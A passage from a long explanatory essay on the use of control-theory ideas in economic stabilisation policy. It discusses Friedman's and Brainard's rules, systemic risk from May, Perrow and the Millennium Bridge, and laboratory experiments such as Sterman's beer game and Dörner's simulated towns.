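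Phillips drew similar practical advice from his models in his 1961 inaugural lecture. As Laidler summarises it, the safest tool is one that a government can use quickly and that affects demand quickly, and the most dangerous is one that has large effects after a long delay. Phillips thought a general sales tax, adjusted often and by small amounts, would work. Active use of monetary policy needed far more knowledge of its timing than anyone had.

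Friedman shared Phillips's worry about monetary policy but thought that a market economy was stable if left alone, and wanted a law fixing the growth of the money supply. Phillips did not share that belief, so he looked for better measurements. Markets have delays too. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) revisits Mordecai Ezekiel's 1938 cobweb model, in which producers set next year's supply by this year's price. If a surplus of 10 lowers the price so much that producers cut back by 22, next year brings a shortage of 12, followed by a surplus of 14.4. If they react weakly enough, the market settles. So a government that does nothing is relying on private reactions being weak enough, which it would also have to measure.

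### Friedman's condition

Friedman put the timing problem into a formula in 1953. Let X be how far income would stray from normal without any policy, and Y what the policy adds or takes away, so that people actually experience X + Y. The standard deviation, σ, measures the typical size of each, and its square is the variance. The correlation, ρ, measures timing. It is −1 if the policy always pushes exactly against the swing, 0 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if the policy always pushes the same way. The variance of income is then

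σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

The policy helps only if this is smaller than σX², the variance without it. Subtracting σX² from both leaves σY² + 2ρσXσY < 0, and dividing by 2σXσY gives Friedman's condition:

ρ < −σY / (2σX)

Suppose the swings and the policy both have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.3, so the policy pushes the right way more often than not. The condition requires a correlation below −0.5, so this policy does harm, raising the variance from 4 to 4 + 4 − 2.4 = 5.6. If the government shrinks the policy to a standard deviation of 0.6, the variance is 4 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 3.64, the lowest possible with this correlation. The typical swing is then less than 5 per cent smaller than with no policy.

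The Nobel committee cited Friedman for demonstrating the complexity of stabilisation policy. Forder and Monnery (2019), in *Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?*, suggest that this formal analysis was his most important contribution to the subject. They add that economists have paid it relatively little attention since 1976, partly because Friedman came to rely on more informal, empirical arguments for fixed rules.

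The algebra does not support doing nothing, either, because a small enough policy helps whenever the correlation is negative. The formula justifies a fixed rule only if governments cannot get the timing right even on average, or will not keep the policy small. Friedman argued the latter, saying that monetary authorities overreact because they forget the delay before their actions work.

Peston (1972), in *Correlation Between Targets and Instruments*, pointed out that economists use "destabilizing" both for policies that raise the variance of output and for policies that make its swings grow without limit. In an economy where half of each gap survives into the next period and a fresh shock arrives each time, the variance of output without any policy is 1.33 times that of the shocks. A policy that subtracts 1.2 times the last gap raises this to 1.96, though each disturbance still dies away.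 If it subtracts 1.6 times the gap, the swings grow without limit. Friedman's condition concerns the increase in variance, while the late correction in the table produces swings that keep growing.

### Brainard's rule

Okun, a former adviser to President Johnson, described an "activist's paradise" in which the policymaker foresees everything, cares only about output, and has powerful tools with no drawbacks. The right size for a policy change is then the gap between actual and target output, divided by the known effect of one unit of policy. In 1967, William Brainard showed how to choose the size when that effect is uncertain.

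Suppose output is 4 below target. One unit of policy raises it by 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the government acts by an amount x, it expects to miss by 4 − x, and the uncertainty adds 0.25x² to the average squared miss, which is therefore

(4 − x)² + 0.25x²

This is smallest where 2(4 − x) = 0.5x, which gives x = 3.2. A government that acted by the full 4 would hit the target on average, but its average squared miss would be 4. Acting by 3.2 leaves output 0.8 short on average but lowers the average squared miss to 3.2. Stronger action makes the outcome more uncertain, and beyond 3.2 the added uncertainty outweighs the benefit of a smaller average shortfall.

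Elevator engineers do the opposite when they are unsure how hard a brake will grip. They fit a stronger one, because a car that stops sooner than planned is still safe, as long as it does not stop violently. In an economy, errors in either direction do harm, since too much stimulus brings inflation and too little leaves people out of work. Okun adds that the side effects of policy tools are another reason for moderation. In 1966 the Federal Reserve stabilised the economy very well, in his view, but high interest rates hurt homebuilding so much that the Fed declined to do the same again.

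### When uncertainty calls for stronger action

Friedman famously warned that monetary policy works with "long and variable lags." Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, found that the variability of lags is a reason to act more gently, but their length is a reason to act more strongly.

That seems to contradict the table because their model has a different kind of delay. Some of the effect arrives immediately and the rest follows gradually, so with a longer lag the government has to act more strongly to make up for the smaller immediate effect. Suppose half of any gap survives to the next period. In their formula, the best policy responds one for one to the gap and also responds to the change in the gap. If 80 per cent of the policy's direct effect arrives at once, the response to the change should be 0.25 times its size. If only 20 per cent does, it should be 4 times.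 Such a large response is safe only if the government knows the lags exactly. When Cooper and Fischer made the lags vary at random, the best response to changes in the gap became weaker.

They also tested Friedman's rule of constant money growth, which ignores the state of the economy. When gaps tended to persist in their models, a weak response to the gap always did better than constant growth, however long or variable the lags. Strong responses could still make the economy unstable. This is good support for cautious correction, although the models describe the economy with a single equation and assume that nobody anticipates policy.

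Brainard's case for caution depends on what the government is unsure about. Suppose the government dislikes using its tools, so that acting by x adds x² to its loss, and whatever gap it leaves open is multiplied by an unknown number next period, when the square of the new gap is added too. If that number is certainly 1, the best response to a gap of 4 is 2. If it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best response rises to 2.2, and with a standard deviation of 1, to 2.7. Because the loss is squared, a gap that grows adds more to it than a gap that shrinks by the same amount takes away, so it is worth closing more of the gap early. A central bank faces this problem when it fears that inflation may feed on itself.

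Brainard also assumes that the government knows how uncertain it is. Engineers developed robust control for cases where they doubt the model itself. They look for a policy that works tolerably well even if the real system differs somewhat from the model. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the approach into economics. They imagine an opponent who considers all the models that are hard to distinguish from the preferred one using the data, and picks the most damaging. In Brainard's example, suppose the government knows only that a unit of policy raises output by somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Brainard's choice of 3.2 could leave output 2.4 short of the target. Acting by the full 4 limits the miss to 2 in either direction, so the robust choice is bolder than Brainard's. The robust choice depends heavily on which models the opponent can pick from, and a government that plans for the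 worst may accept much worse results in likely cases to guard against an unlikely one.

A simpler reply is to choose a modest feedback rule and publish it. The best-known one comes from the economist John Taylor, who proposed in 1993 that a central bank should set its interest rate at

2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × (output gap)

where the output gap is how far output stands above its normal level, in per cent. With inflation at 2 per cent and no gap, the rate is 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4, the rate goes to 7. The increase has to be larger than the rise in inflation, because otherwise borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, people would spend more, and inflation would rise further.

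The Taylor rule is predictable, which meets part of Kydland and Prescott's objection, and its response is fairly small, but it isn't meant to be the best policy in any particular model. Hayes complains that it doesn't account for uncertainty or the danger of a controller causing instability. It also requires an estimate of the output gap, which is hard to measure at the time. Hayes cites Athanasios Orphanides of the Federal Reserve, who argued that overaggressive corrections contributed to the stagnation and inflation of the 1970s, while Ben Bernanke blamed timid policy for part of the depression of the 1930s.

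### Why the engineers and economists drifted apart

Control engineers gave economists a lot of help for about twenty-five years. Derakhshan dates the partnership from an informal evening session at a conference on automatic control at Cranfield on 18 July 1951, where the engineer Arnold Tustin showed that economists' models matched the diagrams engineers drew of feedback systems. By 1978 the two professions had produced about 1,400 publications on the subject. They held a series of joint conferences in the early 1970s, and Cooper and Fischer presented their work on lags at one of them. John Westcott, a professor of control systems at Imperial College, and Kent Wall built a model of the British economy with thirteen estimated equations and used it to calculate which policy tools would best deal with unemployment, inflation, trade and growth.

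In March 1978 a committee under Robert Ball of the London Business School reported on whether the British Treasury should use such methods. It thought they were feasible and likely to be useful for testing models, but would not call them the top priority. Engineering journals that had published many papers on controlling economies soon printed few or none.

Derakhshan gives several reasons. Officials did not trust recommendations from a black box and preferred simpler simulations they could follow. The methods also required someone to put a number on how bad each missed target was, and the usual formula treated a miss in either direction as equally bad. That suits a spacecraft drifting off course, but ministers do not regard unemployment a point below target as equally bad as unemployment a point above it. Objections based on expectations came later.

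Hayes thinks control theory could have dealt with part of that criticism. Lucas described people adjusting to policy and policy adjusting to people, but every feedback system is circular in this way, and engineers know how to check whether it settles down. This counters the claim that all policy is futile, but it does not remove policymakers' temptation to break promises, which comes from their goals.

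Chatelain and Ralf think economists who supported fixed rules delayed robust control and similar tools by a decade or more. In their account, these economists used control theory to describe how households and firms behave but denied that governments could use it. The delay lasted until the success of Taylor's rule made feedback respectable again. The formula succeeded partly because Taylor called it a rule, although Friedman had used the term for policies that do not respond to events at all.

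This is probably partly right, but the models were also failing on their own. Laidler, who had high hopes for the work that followed Phillips, recalls that relationships that had looked stable in data up to the early 1970s collapsed as new figures came in. Inflation had changed how people held money, and productivity growth had slowed without anyone noticing at first. The engineers' methods were sound, but a controller tuned to the economy's old behaviour could easily have made things worse. Some engineers continued anyway. In *Classical Linear-Control Analysis Applied to Business-Cycle Dynamics and Stability*, Wingrove (1983), working at a NASA research centre in California, studied American business cycles and the effect of time lags.

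## Theory: how faults spread in tightly connected systems

Economists who borrow from control theory usually steer one or two numbers, such as output and inflation, and treat the economy as a single object. A real economy consists of millions of firms, banks and households, and trouble often starts in only a few of them. Unlike an elevator fault, which stays in one shaft, this trouble can spread unless the economy's parts are separate enough, and theorists disagree about how separate they are.

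### Hayek and the facts nobody can collect

In his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", Friedrich Hayek, whom Borders follows, explained why connections matter. He returned to the subject in his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, using a distinction drawn by the mathematician Warren Weaver. An insurer that covers 100,000 houses does not know which ones will burn down this year, but it knows roughly how many will. Weaver called such cases, where averages are enough to work with, unorganised complexity. In organised complexity the result also depends on how the individual parts connect, so predicting a particular event requires the facts about each part.

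Hayek classed prices and wages as cases of organised complexity. They depend on what every buyer and seller knows, and nobody can gather all that knowledge in one place. He compared economists to spectators at a ball game, who could probably predict the result if they knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. They can't find that out, but if they know the rules they can say what kinds of move to expect. Hayek called such forecasts pattern predictions. He counted them as science because events can prove them wrong, but a government can't use them to work out the right wage for welders. He concluded that policymakers should work like gardeners, who provide good growing conditions, rather than craftsmen, who shape the object itself.

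Hayek's own example is less convincing. He blamed unemployment mainly on a mismatch between the goods people want to buy and the places where workers and materials have gone. He thought economists neglected this cause because they could not measure it, whereas they could measure the link between total spending and jobs. He called his account correct while admitting that he had no figures for the wages and prices that would cure the mismatch. He also predicted that substantial unemployment was bound to return once inflation stopped accelerating. American unemployment did rise when inflation fell in the early 1980s, but the economists he was attacking would have expected the same from a squeeze on spending, so the success of his pattern prediction does not show which theory is right.

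*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a later analysis of Hayek's method, adds that even someone who had all the facts might lack a theory complete enough to use them.

Hayek's argument is a stronger objection to setting thousands of output targets, as Soviet planners did, than to designing a safety device such as unemployment insurance. The designer of unemployment insurance needs to know roughly how many people will lose their jobs, not which ones. But that number is predictable only while most job losses have separate causes. If a factory's closure ruins its suppliers, and their workers then stop spending in local shops, the losses come together and the total is harder to predict. Insurers face the same problem when a fire spreads from house to house.

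Complexity economics, which developed around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico from the late 1980s, studies such chains. Most economists describe an economy that has settled into balance, whereas Brian Arthur and others at Santa Fe simulated many people who follow rules of thumb and keep changing them. In Arthur's best-known example, 100 people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all forecast an empty bar, they all go, and the forecast is wrong. Arthur gave each simulated person several forecasting rules and let them use whichever had worked best recently. Attendance averaged about 60, although the people who went kept changing.

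That average is a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. But larger simulations of whole economies have many adjustable settings, and very different settings can often reproduce the same history, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the simulation is right.

### Simon's nearly separate parts

Herbert Simon was more hopeful than Hayek about what people can know. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that most complex systems consist of smaller systems, which contain smaller ones still, and that this structure makes them much easier to understand.

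Herbert Simon compared two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he is interrupted, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora assembles ten parts into a stable unit, ten units into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when interrupted. If each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. He undercounted Hora's work, and the exact figure is nearer 2,000, which is still enough to put Tempus out of business. By the same reasoning, the complex systems that exist today are mostly those that evolved from stable smaller ones.

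Simon called such systems nearly decomposable, and illustrated the idea with a building. Its outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after a few hours each room will have a single temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at about the same temperature. So over a short period each room behaves almost independently of the others, and over a longer one it is affected only by their average temperatures.

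An engineer can therefore work on one part at a time. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who has to find the whole combination at once must try about 50 billion billion settings on average. If each dial clicks at the right number, the average falls to about 500. A government that tries a policy in one town and uses the results to decide about the next relies on similar feedback.

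Simon thought that economies were nearly decomposable. The price of steel, for example, depends mostly on a few other goods, such as ore and coal, and on broad totals such as the general price level. But he made an exception for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most other parts of the economy. That exception matters a great deal for Santens, because a basic income works through household budgets. The effects of a subsidy for one industry's machines might stay mostly within that industry, while a monthly payment to every adult would affect nearly every part of the economy at once.

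The strength of the links can also change. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, is a problem for near-decomposability. A wall that keeps out a neighbour's warm air may not keep out a fire, and a supplier can ignore a customer who pays a week late but may go under if the customer never pays. Data from calm years would then make the parts of an economy look more separate than they are in a crisis.

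### May's stability condition

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist, worked out how much connection a system can bear. Imagine a large number of species, each of which would return to its normal population after a small disturbance if it lived alone, at a rate set to 1. Then connect some of them at random, so that each link pushes the other species' numbers up or down with equal probability. Allesina Lab, a group of theoretical ecologists, gives the result as a short formula. With S species, a share C of the possible links in place, and links of typical strength σ, the system is almost certainly stable if

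σ × √(S × C) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is more than 1.

In a system of 100 parts, with links of strength 0.3 and one pair in ten connected, each part is affected by about ten others. Some of these effects push up and others down, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows only with the square root of their number. That gives 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, just under the limit of 1, so disturbances die out. With 200 parts and the same share of pairs connected, each part is affected by about twenty others, and 0.3 × √20 = 1.34. Small disturbances now grow, although no part is weaker and no link is stronger. Making the larger system stable again would require weakening the typical link to about 0.22 or cutting nearly half of the links.

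May also gave an example that supports Simon. Almost no random systems of twelve species were stable when 15 per cent of pairs were connected. When he put the same number of links inside three separate groups of four, 35 per cent of the systems were stable.

Real networks are not random, and according to Allesina Lab the formula is hard to reconcile with nature, where many species live together in dense webs. Allesina and Tang (2012) extended May's condition to specific types of link. When foxes eat rabbits, more rabbits lead to more foxes, which lead to fewer rabbits, so each pair forms a negative feedback loop. If every link is of this type and strengths follow a bell curve, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75, and the 200-part system at 1.34 is stable. If the links are instead an even mixture of competition and mutual help, which create positive feedback, the limit falls to about 0.61,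 and even the 100-part system at 0.95 is unstable. The number of connections in an economy is therefore little guide to its stability unless we know whether they shrink or enlarge disturbances.

May later applied this kind of reasoning to finance with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. In a 2011 article, they argued that banks had used increasingly complex financial contracts to reduce their own risks, while hardly anyone considered how the contracts affected the whole system. Lowering each bank's own risk can raise the risk to the whole system. Suppose each of ten banks has lent 100 to a different industry and can absorb losses of 5. If one industry's loans lose 40 per cent of their value, its bank loses 40 and fails, but the other nine are unharmed. If all ten banks instead spread their lending equally over the ten industries, each loses only 4 and they all survive. But if one industry's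 loans lose 60 per cent, each bank loses 6 and all ten fail.

Haldane and May therefore wanted regulators to look at variety across banks as well as the safety of each one. They also suggested larger buffers against losses and something like May's separate groups, so that a failure in one part would not reach the rest. In Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, the physicist Neil Johnson said that nobody should base policy on a toy model without rigorous statistical checks, any more than they should fly in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747. The economist Thomas Lux thought it essential to use existing knowledge of networks in studying banking risk. Johnson is right about exact limits, since nobody can calculate a safe number of banks from May's formula. But the case for larger buffers hardly depends on the formula, because a bank that can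 absorb a loss of 10 survives both of the losses above in the shared system.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant that safety devices are themselves parts with connections. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that two properties together make some accidents inevitable, or "normal". One is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where parts are so closely connected that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Either property is manageable alone, because operators can recover if they have time to understand a fault or know at once what to do.

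Perrow thought that adding safeguards could make matters worse, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents in hospitals, came to similar views in a widely read list, "How Complex Systems Fail". He wrote that a large system always contains many small faults, and keeps running because it has spare capacity and its staff work around them. A disaster needs several faults at once, so looking for a single root cause is a mistake. He also thought that people who know the outcome tend to believe the warnings were clearer than they were, and that every repair changes the system and may introduce a new way for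 it to fail. Cook was summarising experience and did not test these statements, but they fit the Glória accident well, because several mistakes had to come together before anyone died.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's criticism of safeguards but think he was too pessimistic because he considered only one way to make a system safer, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, or loosen the connections between parts, and these methods are often cheaper and more effective. Engineers can even prepare for accidents they haven't foreseen. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

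Santens recommends basic income partly because it adds redundancy, which these authors rank among the least effective and most expensive forms of protection. But an unconditional payment is also a very simple device, and like a lifeboat it does not require anyone to predict the cause of the trouble.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers answered Perrow by studying organisations with very good safety records, which they called high reliability organisations. They observed two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams. They credited the safety records to leaders who made safety a priority, constant learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy. If they are right, good management can make even a complex and tightly coupled system safe.

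Dulac and colleagues doubt that these systems were tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime a carrier can delay its landings or send aircraft elsewhere. The space shuttle was a harder case, since at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights despite unresolved problems in critical parts. They also point out that most organisations have a main purpose other than safety. That is certainly true of banks and firms, and a finance minister cannot order an economy to keep the kind of spacing that gives air traffic controllers time to correct mistakes.

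Parts of an economy do have this kind of slack, however. Wage contracts last for months, shops keep stock, and many families have some savings, so a fall in sales takes time to affect households. But lenders can withdraw money from a bank within hours, so Perrow's argument applies much more strongly to banking than to most of the labour market.

Perrow's theory of system accidents may not explain the banking collapse of 2008. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* describes the crisis as a system accident, arguing that bad loans in one small corner of the American mortgage market could hardly have destroyed banks on two continents by themselves. Perrow disagreed. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), he accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but blamed powerful people who knew how much risk they were imposing on their firms, their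 clients and everyone else. If Perrow was right, loosening the connections would not have been enough, because the people in charge had reasons to tighten them again.

### The theorem of the second best

Economists have also proved that a repair can do harm. An economy that uses its resources as well as possible has to meet many conditions, such as every price covering the full cost of production and no more. In their theorem of the second best, published in 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, it may no longer be best to meet the others.

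A hypothetical town has a single cement works. Buyers would take 1,000 tonnes at £11 a tonne, and each £1 cut in price would sell another 1,000. Each tonne costs £2 to make and creates dust that does £6 of damage to the neighbours, for which the owner pays nothing. The town has two faults, a monopoly and unpaid pollution. The table compares what happens when the government repairs neither, one or both. The last column gives the value of the cement to its buyers minus the production cost and the damage.

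| What the government does | Price per tonne | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £7 | 5,000 | £7,500 |
| Breaks up the monopoly | £2 | 10,000 | −£10,000 |
| Taxes the dust at £6 a tonne | £10 | 2,000 | £6,000 |
| Does both | £8 | 4,000 | £8,000 |

The monopolist keeps the price high and sells less than competing firms would, which limits the dust. Introducing competition without the tax therefore makes the town much worse off. The tax without competition also does harm, because the monopolist then cuts output that was already close to the right amount. Elevators rarely have faults that offset each other like this, and replacing a worn rope with a sound one does not make the car more dangerous.

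Opponents of economic engineering can cite the theorem against tinkering, but it applies equally to deregulation. A government that deregulates one market while leaving others distorted has no guarantee of an improvement. Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that a partial reform can do harm, so economists have to estimate its effects in each case. Simon's argument helps to identify which faults are likely to interact. Faults in markets that barely affect each other can hardly offset each other, so a government can repair them separately with little risk. In the cement works, both faults affect the decision about how much to produce, so the government has to deal with them together.

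### The Millennium Bridge

On 10 June 2000, up to 100,000 people crossed London's new Millennium Bridge, as many as 2,000 at a time. It swayed sideways so much that some of them clung to the rails, and its operators closed it two days later. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, used the bridge as an engineering analogy for financial markets because its load, the people walking across it, reacted to the structure.

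A walker presses down with a force of about 250 newtons and pushes sideways with about 25, alternately left and right. If people walk at random, the sideways pushes should mostly cancel. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone shifted at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made them shift again. Danielsson and Shin argue that this feedback made people almost certain to end up in step, although the chance of a thousand strangers doing so at random seems close to zero. They call risk of this sort endogenous, meaning that the system itself creates or enlarges it.

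Danielsson and Shin think markets are more like poker than roulette, because the outcome depends on what the other players do. Traders who must sell when prices fall push prices down further, which forces others to sell. Most bank risk models treat losses like a spin of a roulette wheel, which nobody's bet can influence. That assumption does little harm on ordinary days, but banks have risk models mainly to prepare for unusual ones.

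Later research corrected the engineering explanation of the Millennium Bridge's sway. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed observations from almost 30 bridges and found little evidence that people walked in step. On the Toda Park Bridge in Japan, one of the best-documented cases, at most a fifth of pedestrians did. The researchers explain the sway by imagining two walkers with exactly opposite steps, whose sideways pushes cancel while the bridge is still. If the bridge moves left, one walker's leg leans more and the other's leans less, so one push grows and the other shrinks. This leaves a small net push to the left, in the direction the bridge is already moving.

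On average, each walker takes away a little of the bridge's damping, the property that makes a sway die out. Danielsson and Shin report that in the tests after the closure the sway began to grow sharply at about 156 people. If each removes an equal share, 78 people remove half the damping and 155 remove nearly all of it. The bridge still looks calm at that point, and an LSE post compares it to a financial system in a long quiet spell just before a crisis. In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, two of the bridge's engineers warn that good behaviour below the critical number of walkers does not predict behaviour above it.

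The correction makes the analogy more worrying for markets. In the older account, regulators could prevent a crash by ensuring that banks did not all use the same model. But if uncoordinated walkers can shake a bridge, traders with different models might still destabilise a market, as long as their average reaction pushes prices further in the direction they are already moving. Belykh and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism might help explain global economic cycles, though that is still speculation.

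But the engineers fixed the bridge without asking anyone to walk differently. In July 2000 they put 100 people on the deck and found that the average force the walkers exerted was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed. They could then calculate how much damping a crowd of any size would require. Stiffening the bridge enough would have meant making it more than ten times as stiff, so they chose 37 fluid dampers, which resist movement much as a car's shock absorbers do. They planned for two people per square metre, compared with about 1.5 on the opening day. Belykh and colleagues confirm that the added dampers cured the problem. Engineers can therefore design for a load that reacts, provided that its reaction is steady enough to measure.

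Traders' reactions are less steady than pedestrians', because they depend partly on how safe the market looks. *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market in which perceived risk affects what traders do, and their actions determine the actual risk. Danielsson and Shin's earlier paper describes how several quiet, profitable years before the 1998 crisis encouraged hedge funds to borrow more. Pedestrians have no comparable reason to crowd onto a bridge because it has stopped swaying, and above about 1.8 people per square metre they can barely walk, so they push less. Financial borrowing has no such natural limit. Someone designing a damper for a market would also have to limit borrowing, the equivalent of limiting the number of walkers, which the bridge's engineers had been able to avoid.

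## Laboratory experiments: people steering simulated economies

Nobody knows the exact rules of a real economy, so when a policy disappoints, it is hard to tell whether the policymaker made a mistake or had bad luck. An experimenter who builds a small economy on a board or a computer knows its rules, and can therefore calculate how well a player could have done and look for the mistake that explains why the player fell short.

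### The beer game

John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran the best-known experiment of this kind with the beer distribution game, which MIT had used to teach management students for almost thirty years. Four players form a supply chain of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, and the new beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players try to keep their joint costs down, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what drinkers buy.

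In the beer game, customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they switch to eight for the rest of the game. This is the only outside change. Sterman (1987) reports in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* that the retailer ran short and ordered extra, which emptied the wholesaler's stock, and so on up the chain. The factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, a rise of 28 in response to a rise of 4 in customer demand. Shortages were worst between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer on order arrived, and by week 30 the players had far more than they could sell.

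Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and analysed the eleven without bookkeeping errors, which had 44 players. The average team's costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used the same information. The most erratic games were slightly more likely to contain bookkeeping errors, so the players he left out probably did a little worse than those he kept.

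A short formula accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the players' orders:

orders = expected sales + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

Here a is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and b is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. Costs were lowest when both were 1, meaning that the player made up the whole shortfall at once but counted every case already on order. The players' average b was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of their outstanding orders. Sterman compares players who undercount their orders to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

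Each week, the factory in a team called Grizzly ordered extra to cover 65 per cent of its shortfall, ignoring what it had already ordered. A factory that does this when it is 30 cases short orders about 20 extra cases a week for three weeks before any arrive, for a total of twice what it needs. The Grizzly factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases, while its distributor's orders fell to about five a week. In a team called Suds, the distributor's orders also climbed to 50 cases a week, but the factory took account of everything it had on order, and its orders rose less than the distributor's.

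Grizzly made the same mistake as a government that orders a second correction before the first has taken effect, which in control theory makes late corrections unstable. The lowest-cost rule in the beer game avoids this by making a full correction and subtracting the corrections already on their way, not by responding more weakly.

Afterwards Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought drinkers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They blamed the drinkers for their losses, and some could not believe the actual figures. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, although even with a perfect forecast, a player who ignores beer ordered but not yet delivered will do badly.

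Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told everyone in the supply chain how likely each level of demand was. Orders still swung more widely further up the chain, so the players' ignorance of likely demand could not fully explain the swings.

Sterman suspects that the same error arises in markets where each firm knows its own plans but not its competitors', although he does not think that real managers forget what they have ordered. If ten developers each see room for one more office block and all build one, the city ends up with nine too many. He noted that commercial construction, farm goods and machine tools, where investment is slow and firms know little of each other's plans, are among the least stable markets. American production from 1947 to 1987 also fits the results of the game, with larger swings in raw materials than in consumer goods. That is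 weaker evidence, because other things could cause the same pattern. For example, people postpone buying a car in a recession but still buy bread.

### Running an industry with every figure on the screen

Players of the beer game work under time pressure and see little of the supply chain. In another experiment, Sterman gave 49 people complete information and no time limit, and each ran a simulated industry alone. The industry made machines for itself as well as for the rest of the economy, so every order for new capacity added to the demand that the player was trying to meet. The players included MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents (Sterman 1989, *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*).

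The industry starts in balance, with a capacity of 500 units. In the third period, orders from the rest of the economy rise permanently from 450 to 500. A tenth of capacity wears out each period and must be replaced from the industry's own output, so the new balance requires a capacity K that satisfies K = 500 + 0.1K, or about 556. A perfect player would temporarily raise capacity to 630 to clear the backlog and would restore balance five periods after orders rise.

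| | Perfect play | Players' average |
|---|---|---|
| First peak in capacity | 630 | 2,232 |
| Largest order in one period | 260 | 629 |
| Score (average gap between demand and capacity) | 19 | 591 |

The players' average score was 31 times the best possible, or about 23 times without one disastrous game. Even the best player scored 78, four times the best possible, and only four of the 49 players restored balance within the game's 36 periods.

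In a typical game the backlog grew, so the player ordered more capacity, which made the backlog grow faster. When the new capacity caught up, demand collapsed and left the player with about three times too much capacity. The player then ordered nothing for many periods, let capacity fall too low, and started another cycle.

Sterman's formula again fitted most players well, and on average they again gave less weight to orders not yet delivered than to the current shortage. A single firm that is short of machines can sensibly follow this rule of thumb and order more, because its purchases hardly affect total demand. But when the whole industry does so, the extra orders make the shortage worse.

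### Dörner's mayors

Sterman's players made one decision per period, but in the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began putting volunteers in charge of whole simulated communities. In Dörner (1983), *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, he remarked that newspapers are full of letters from people sure they could do a politician's job better if given the chance. His experiments gave volunteers a simulated version of that chance.

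One group governed Tanaland, an imaginary region in Africa, with almost unlimited powers. Players improved the food supply and medical care, births rose, deaths fell, and for years everything went well. According to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a blogger's notes on Dörner's later book, famine typically broke out in the 88th month. The food supply grew by roughly the same amount each year, while the population grew by a percentage. For example, a region might start with 1,000 people and food for 1,200. If its population grows by 5 per cent a year and its food supply by enough for 30 more people a year, it still has spare food for about 100 people after four years. After seven years, 1,407 people share food for 1,410, and a year later 37 people have nothing to eat.

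Other volunteers played the mayor of Lohhausen, a small town whose main employer was a town-owned watch factory. The simulation had more than 2,000 variables, and the players, who were students, took about ten hours to get through ten simulated years (Dörner and Funke, 2017, *Complex Problem Solving*).

Dörner compared the most successful mayors with the least successful. The good ones worked out what a vague goal such as a better life for citizens meant in practice, set priorities, and kept to them from one session to the next. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the bad mayors. They also made more decisions and backed each aim with several measures, so a plan to end a housing shortage covered financing as well as construction. The bad mayors either dropped each problem as soon as a more conspicuous one appeared or became absorbed in a detail. *Dietrich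 Dorner* (2008), a blog post about the same research, reports that there were 48 mayors and that the good ones tested their theories about the town, while the bad ones treated theirs as facts.

Some players in Dörner's simulations reacted badly to failure. They threatened factory workers with execution for sabotage when production fell, or turned a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. Others developed headaches or overslept and missed their sessions.

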